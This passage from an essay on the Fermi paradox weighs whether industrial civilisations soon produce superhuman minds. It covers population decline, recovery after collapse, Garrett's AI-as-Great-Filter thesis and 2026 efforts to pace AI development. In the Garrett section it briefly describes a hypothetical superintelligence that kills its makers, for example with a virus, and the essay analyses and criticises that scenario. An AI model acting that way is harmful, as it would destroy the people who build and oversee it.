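A constant p is also doubtful. Leslie believed that a civilisation that survived the next five centuries could last for millions of years. At a constant 0.07 per cent, fewer than one civilisation in a thousand would last even 10,000 years, so he must have expected the danger to pass. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build AI.

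Robin Hanson's term "Great Filter" refers to whatever makes advanced civilisations so rare that we see none. Many writers look for a single obstacle that almost no species gets past. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that the ordinary statistics of survival in a dangerous universe are enough to explain the rarity. The bottom row of the table shows how this could work without a great disaster common to every civilisation.

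### Running out of people

A civilisation could also stop advancing because it has too few people to produce new ideas. Women in most rich countries now have fewer than two children each, and a population needs slightly more than two to avoid shrinking. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens to growth if this continues. He used his own research equation, but counted everyone as a researcher, since people can have ideas while doing other work:

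growth rate of A = αN^λ / A^β

N = N₀e^(−ηt)

Here A is the economy's stock of ideas, N is the number of people, α is a constant and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. While a population grows, extra people can make up for ideas getting harder to find. Once it shrinks, growth slows for both reasons, and A approaches a ceiling:

final A / present A = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

In this formula g is the present growth rate of A, and income per person rises in step with A. Jones takes λ and β from the studies of research productivity by Bloom and his colleagues, which give either 1 and 3 or 0.75 and 2. If A now grows by 1 per cent a year, the results are:

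| Yearly fall in population | Final income compared with today's | Years to complete half of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 to 2.5 times | 85 to 133 |
| 1% | 1.6 to 1.9 times | 49 to 73 |

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero. The decline in population causes this stagnation, whatever the population's size. In his model, even a small population would keep having ideas and getting richer for ever if it stayed constant, though more and more slowly. He also finds that if a society waits too long to raise its birth rate, even the best policy may no longer restore growth.

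On these figures, technology would improve by less than two doublings in total, but Garrett's formula requires twenty. A civilisation whose population began to shrink soon after it built its first computers might never complete the first interval.

However, Jones's numbers describe a whole economy, and computing has improved much faster than that. For chips, data from Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of about 5, so if λ is 1, β is 0.2. Suppose that chips double in power every two years and the number of chip researchers falls by 1 per cent a year. Jones's formula then allows about fifteen more doublings, a roughly 30,000-fold improvement. That would be plenty for a civilisation that already had nearly enough computing power, but ENIAC was 44 doublings short of Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain. A government could also move researchers into computing from other fields. *From Balanced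 Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for the economy as a whole, in which productivity can outpace a falling population if research is effective enough.

Developing better chips takes a large economy as well as many researchers. In 1998 the industry spent $20 to $30 billion on research, which was less than a thousandth of world output. An economy a hundredth the size of the world's would have had to spend about 8 per cent of its output to do the same research. Today a leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. A small civilisation could keep its power grids and radio stations running and still be unable to afford better chips. It would more likely advance slowly than stop altogether.

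Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that shrinking populations are the Great Filter. He expects any intelligent species to reduce infant deaths, invent contraception and come to prefer other things to raising children. He assumes that the world's birth rate falls to about 1.35 children per woman and stays there. The population then drops to 10 million in 2549 and 10,000 in 3002. If the rate falls to 0.6 instead, the population reaches 10,000 in 2434.

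Extrapolating a birth rate for a thousand years is very speculative. Jones mentions that it could recover if groups with many children make up a growing share of the population. Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, for example, has had more than seven births per woman in recent decades. The population decline in Dougan's main forecast is also too slow to threaten a civilisation on Earth's schedule. He expects that in 2300, 355 years after ENIAC, there will be a billion people, about as many as in 1800.

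Both arguments depend on people doing the research. The United Nations expects world population to peak in 2084. If human-level AI exists by then, the number of researchers will no longer depend on births. Jones accepts that AI could keep living standards rising while the population falls. Dougan assumes that machines will remain tools and stop working when the last people die. A shrinking population is therefore a serious obstacle only for a civilisation that is slow to automate research.

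### Rebuilding after a collapse

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy an industrial economy in much less time. Dick thinks it "unduly pessimistic" to expect such a catastrophe to wipe out civilisation. In his view, some part of the world would survive a nuclear war well enough that people wouldn't have to start again from scratch.

Luisa Rodriguez, who studies global catastrophes, examined several scenarios in 2020, including one in which 99.99 per cent of people die. That would leave about 800,000 people today, and she judged extinction in the following decades unlikely even then. Survival doesn't guarantee a second industrial revolution. The survivors would have advantages that James Watt's generation lacked, such as libraries, scrap metal and the knowledge that engines and radios are possible. Their main disadvantage would be scarcer fuel. Britain industrialised with coal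 that miners could reach using hand tools and simple pumps, and people have since burned much of the coal that accessible.

The science writer Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, has looked for substitutes for coal. Charcoal can replace it in smelting, as it still does in part of Brazil's iron industry, and rivers can drive generators. But charcoal requires enormous areas of forest, which would compete with farms for land. Dartnell concluded that industrialising without coal would be very difficult but might be possible. William MacAskill, a co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is more optimistic and thinks recovery is likely. He is still worried enough about fuel that his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* argues for leaving some easily reached coal in the ground as insurance.

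Nobody has ever industrialised without fossil fuels, so any account of recovery after a collapse is an educated guess. One collapse would probably cause a delay, which could be long, since England took 690 years to get from the Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086, to Watt's engine. Repeated collapses are more likely to end in a permanent halt, because each attempt to industrialise would leave less fuel for the next.

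### Whether AI ends civilisations

Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is itself the reason civilisations don't last. His argument runs:

1. AI advances much faster than space travel. Superintelligence may be a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries.
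2. A civilisation confined to one planet can lose everything in one disaster.
3. AI makes such a disaster likely. Rival groups may build it into their weapons and start a nuclear war that moves too fast for anyone to stop, or a superintelligence may decide that its makers are a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with a virus.
4. Therefore almost all technical civilisations collapse about 100 to 200 years after they begin communicating by radio.

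With this lifetime and the same optimistic values that Garrett later used for his detection window, the Drake equation gives only one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time. He notes that this is consistent with the failure of every search so far.

That agreement is weak evidence. A lifetime of 1,000 years would give ten civilisations among more than a hundred billion stars, and present searches would very probably miss those too. Garrett also says that biologists use much lower values for the other terms. With those values, the galaxy would be almost empty even if civilisations lasted far longer. The figure of 100 to 200 years comes from his guess about how quickly AI arrives compared with space settlement, and no data on the fate of civilisations support it.

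A nuclear war before superintelligence would prevent or delay the transition. But a civilisation killed by its own superintelligence would already have passed through both intervals, so its destruction would not count against the claim that industrial civilisations soon produce superhuman minds.

A civilisation destroyed by its own AI would leave the machines behind. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that a machine civilisation should spread and become visible, and astronomers have found no sign of one. Garrett takes this lack of signs as further support for a filter, which requires that the machines usually perish too. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation that survived this danger would have good reasons to send out at least a few quiet probes, for example to preserve life or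 knowledge. Such probes could be here unnoticed.

Garrett's own 2025 paper suggests that long-lived but undetectable civilisations, rather than self-destruction, could explain the silence. If both explanations fit, we can't use the silence to estimate how often AI ends a civilisation.

His proposed escape is to settle several planets, so that if one suffers a disaster, the others can learn from it. This would help against a nuclear war but is less convincing against a superintelligence. A commenter at Centauri Dreams points out that a superintelligence could reach the colonies before the settlers did.

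### Dick's Intelligence Principle

A healthy, growing civilisation might also decide not to build superior minds. Dick thinks that such decisions won't last. According to his Intelligence Principle, the drive to gain and keep knowledge does more than anything else to shape how cultures evolve, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He supports it with an argument from competition:

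1. Knowledge and intelligence give people, groups and societies an advantage over their rivals.
2. In the evolution of our own species, greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other humans.
3. Cultural evolution works the same way, so a society that refuses to improve its intelligence risks losing to one that does, or to AI.
4. Therefore any society that is able to increase its intelligence will do so, or refuse at its own peril.

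The argument works best for a world of rival powers. A society could refuse without falling behind anyone if one government ruled the whole planet, or if all states could check what the others were building. Dick's evidence from our species is also a poor guide to what societies will choose, because nobody chose to evolve a larger brain. In *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity’s cosmic future* (2015), Tomislav Miletić adopts the principle but admits that we can't predict whether an alien culture would reject postbiological life for religious or philosophical reasons.

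On Earth, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known case for refusing. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, and that governments should regulate biotechnology to protect it. He thought this could work because governments already control other dangerous technologies, including nuclear and chemical weapons. Dick replies that such objections may lose their force in the long term.

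Long timescales favour Dick's argument, because a ban must hold every year, and a society that wants to build a superior mind needs to succeed only once. If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a millennium. On average it would delay the transition by about a hundred years. To prevent the transition permanently, a society would need an institution more durable than any that people have created. Dick quotes MacGowan and Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that such a society would have to keep its machines well below its own intelligence and destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals.

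Limits on gene editing show that restraint can hold for a while. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for his experiment on embryos. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed national policies and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, though five of the 75 had possible exceptions. But this is a weak test of Dick's principle, because nobody can yet raise intelligence by editing genes, so a country that forbids it gives up no advantage.

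### Attempts to slow AI

AI is a harder test, because the companies and countries that slow down could lose a great deal. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is very close to Dick's argument.

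A few companies have slowed down briefly anyway. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and added security controls after a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the world needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions.

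At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considered the delay very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

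The AI Futures Project, which produces the AI Futures Model, estimated how much these measures would achieve. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two to three days for the six-week delay, measured by when dangerous capabilities arrive, though he and his colleagues think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run while its research continued. The waiting periods would have larger effects if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

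| Wait before a new model can help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The estimates come from a single model with very uncertain inputs, but even if they are too low by a factor of ten, the longest delay in the table would be about four years. A delay of that length hardly matters to a claim about centuries, although it could matter a great deal to whether the transition goes well.

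Amodei calls halting AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties, in which the leading laboratories would have to show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company means it.

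All of these proposals are for a delay. Lifland wants to keep people from building the most dangerous systems only until they know how to make them safe. If there is some yearly chance of a permanent halt for other reasons, a delay raises the chance of never reaching superhuman intelligence. At 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause raises it by about 1 percentage point. The pause would still make success more likely if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

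So far, events on Earth support Dick's competitive argument, at least where rivals are close together and the prize is large. They are little help in predicting what a united civilisation would do, because Earth has never had one.

### Minds that don't need technology

Dick assumes that intelligence and technology advance together. Olev Vinn questions this in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* (2026). He defines a civilisation as a set of technologies that help intelligent beings exist, think and explore, and argues that humans need these technologies because their own abilities are limited. People write because they forget, build telescopes because their eyes are weak, and use computers because they can consider only a little at a time. A mind with perfect memory, unlimited senses and direct contact with other minds would have no use for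 these technologies.

Vinn concludes that such minds might exist without ever having built a machine, or might arise in a technological civilisation and then abandon its tools. In either case, the most advanced minds in the universe would leave no radio signals or giant structures for astronomers to find.

Elephants and dolphins are intelligent but have no technology beyond the simplest tools, so some intelligence can exist without industry. But Vinn does not explain how evolution could produce a mind with boundless memory and senses. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and breed, and a brain's energy needs limit how large it can usefully become.

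His second possibility is compatible with a short gap, since the civilisation builds superhuman minds before it gives up its machines. The first doesn't contradict the claim about industrial civilisations either, because it concerns species that never industrialise. But it makes conclusions about the whole universe harder to draw. Even if every industrial civilisation produced superhuman minds within 300 years, most of the intelligent species in the galaxy might never have become industrial.
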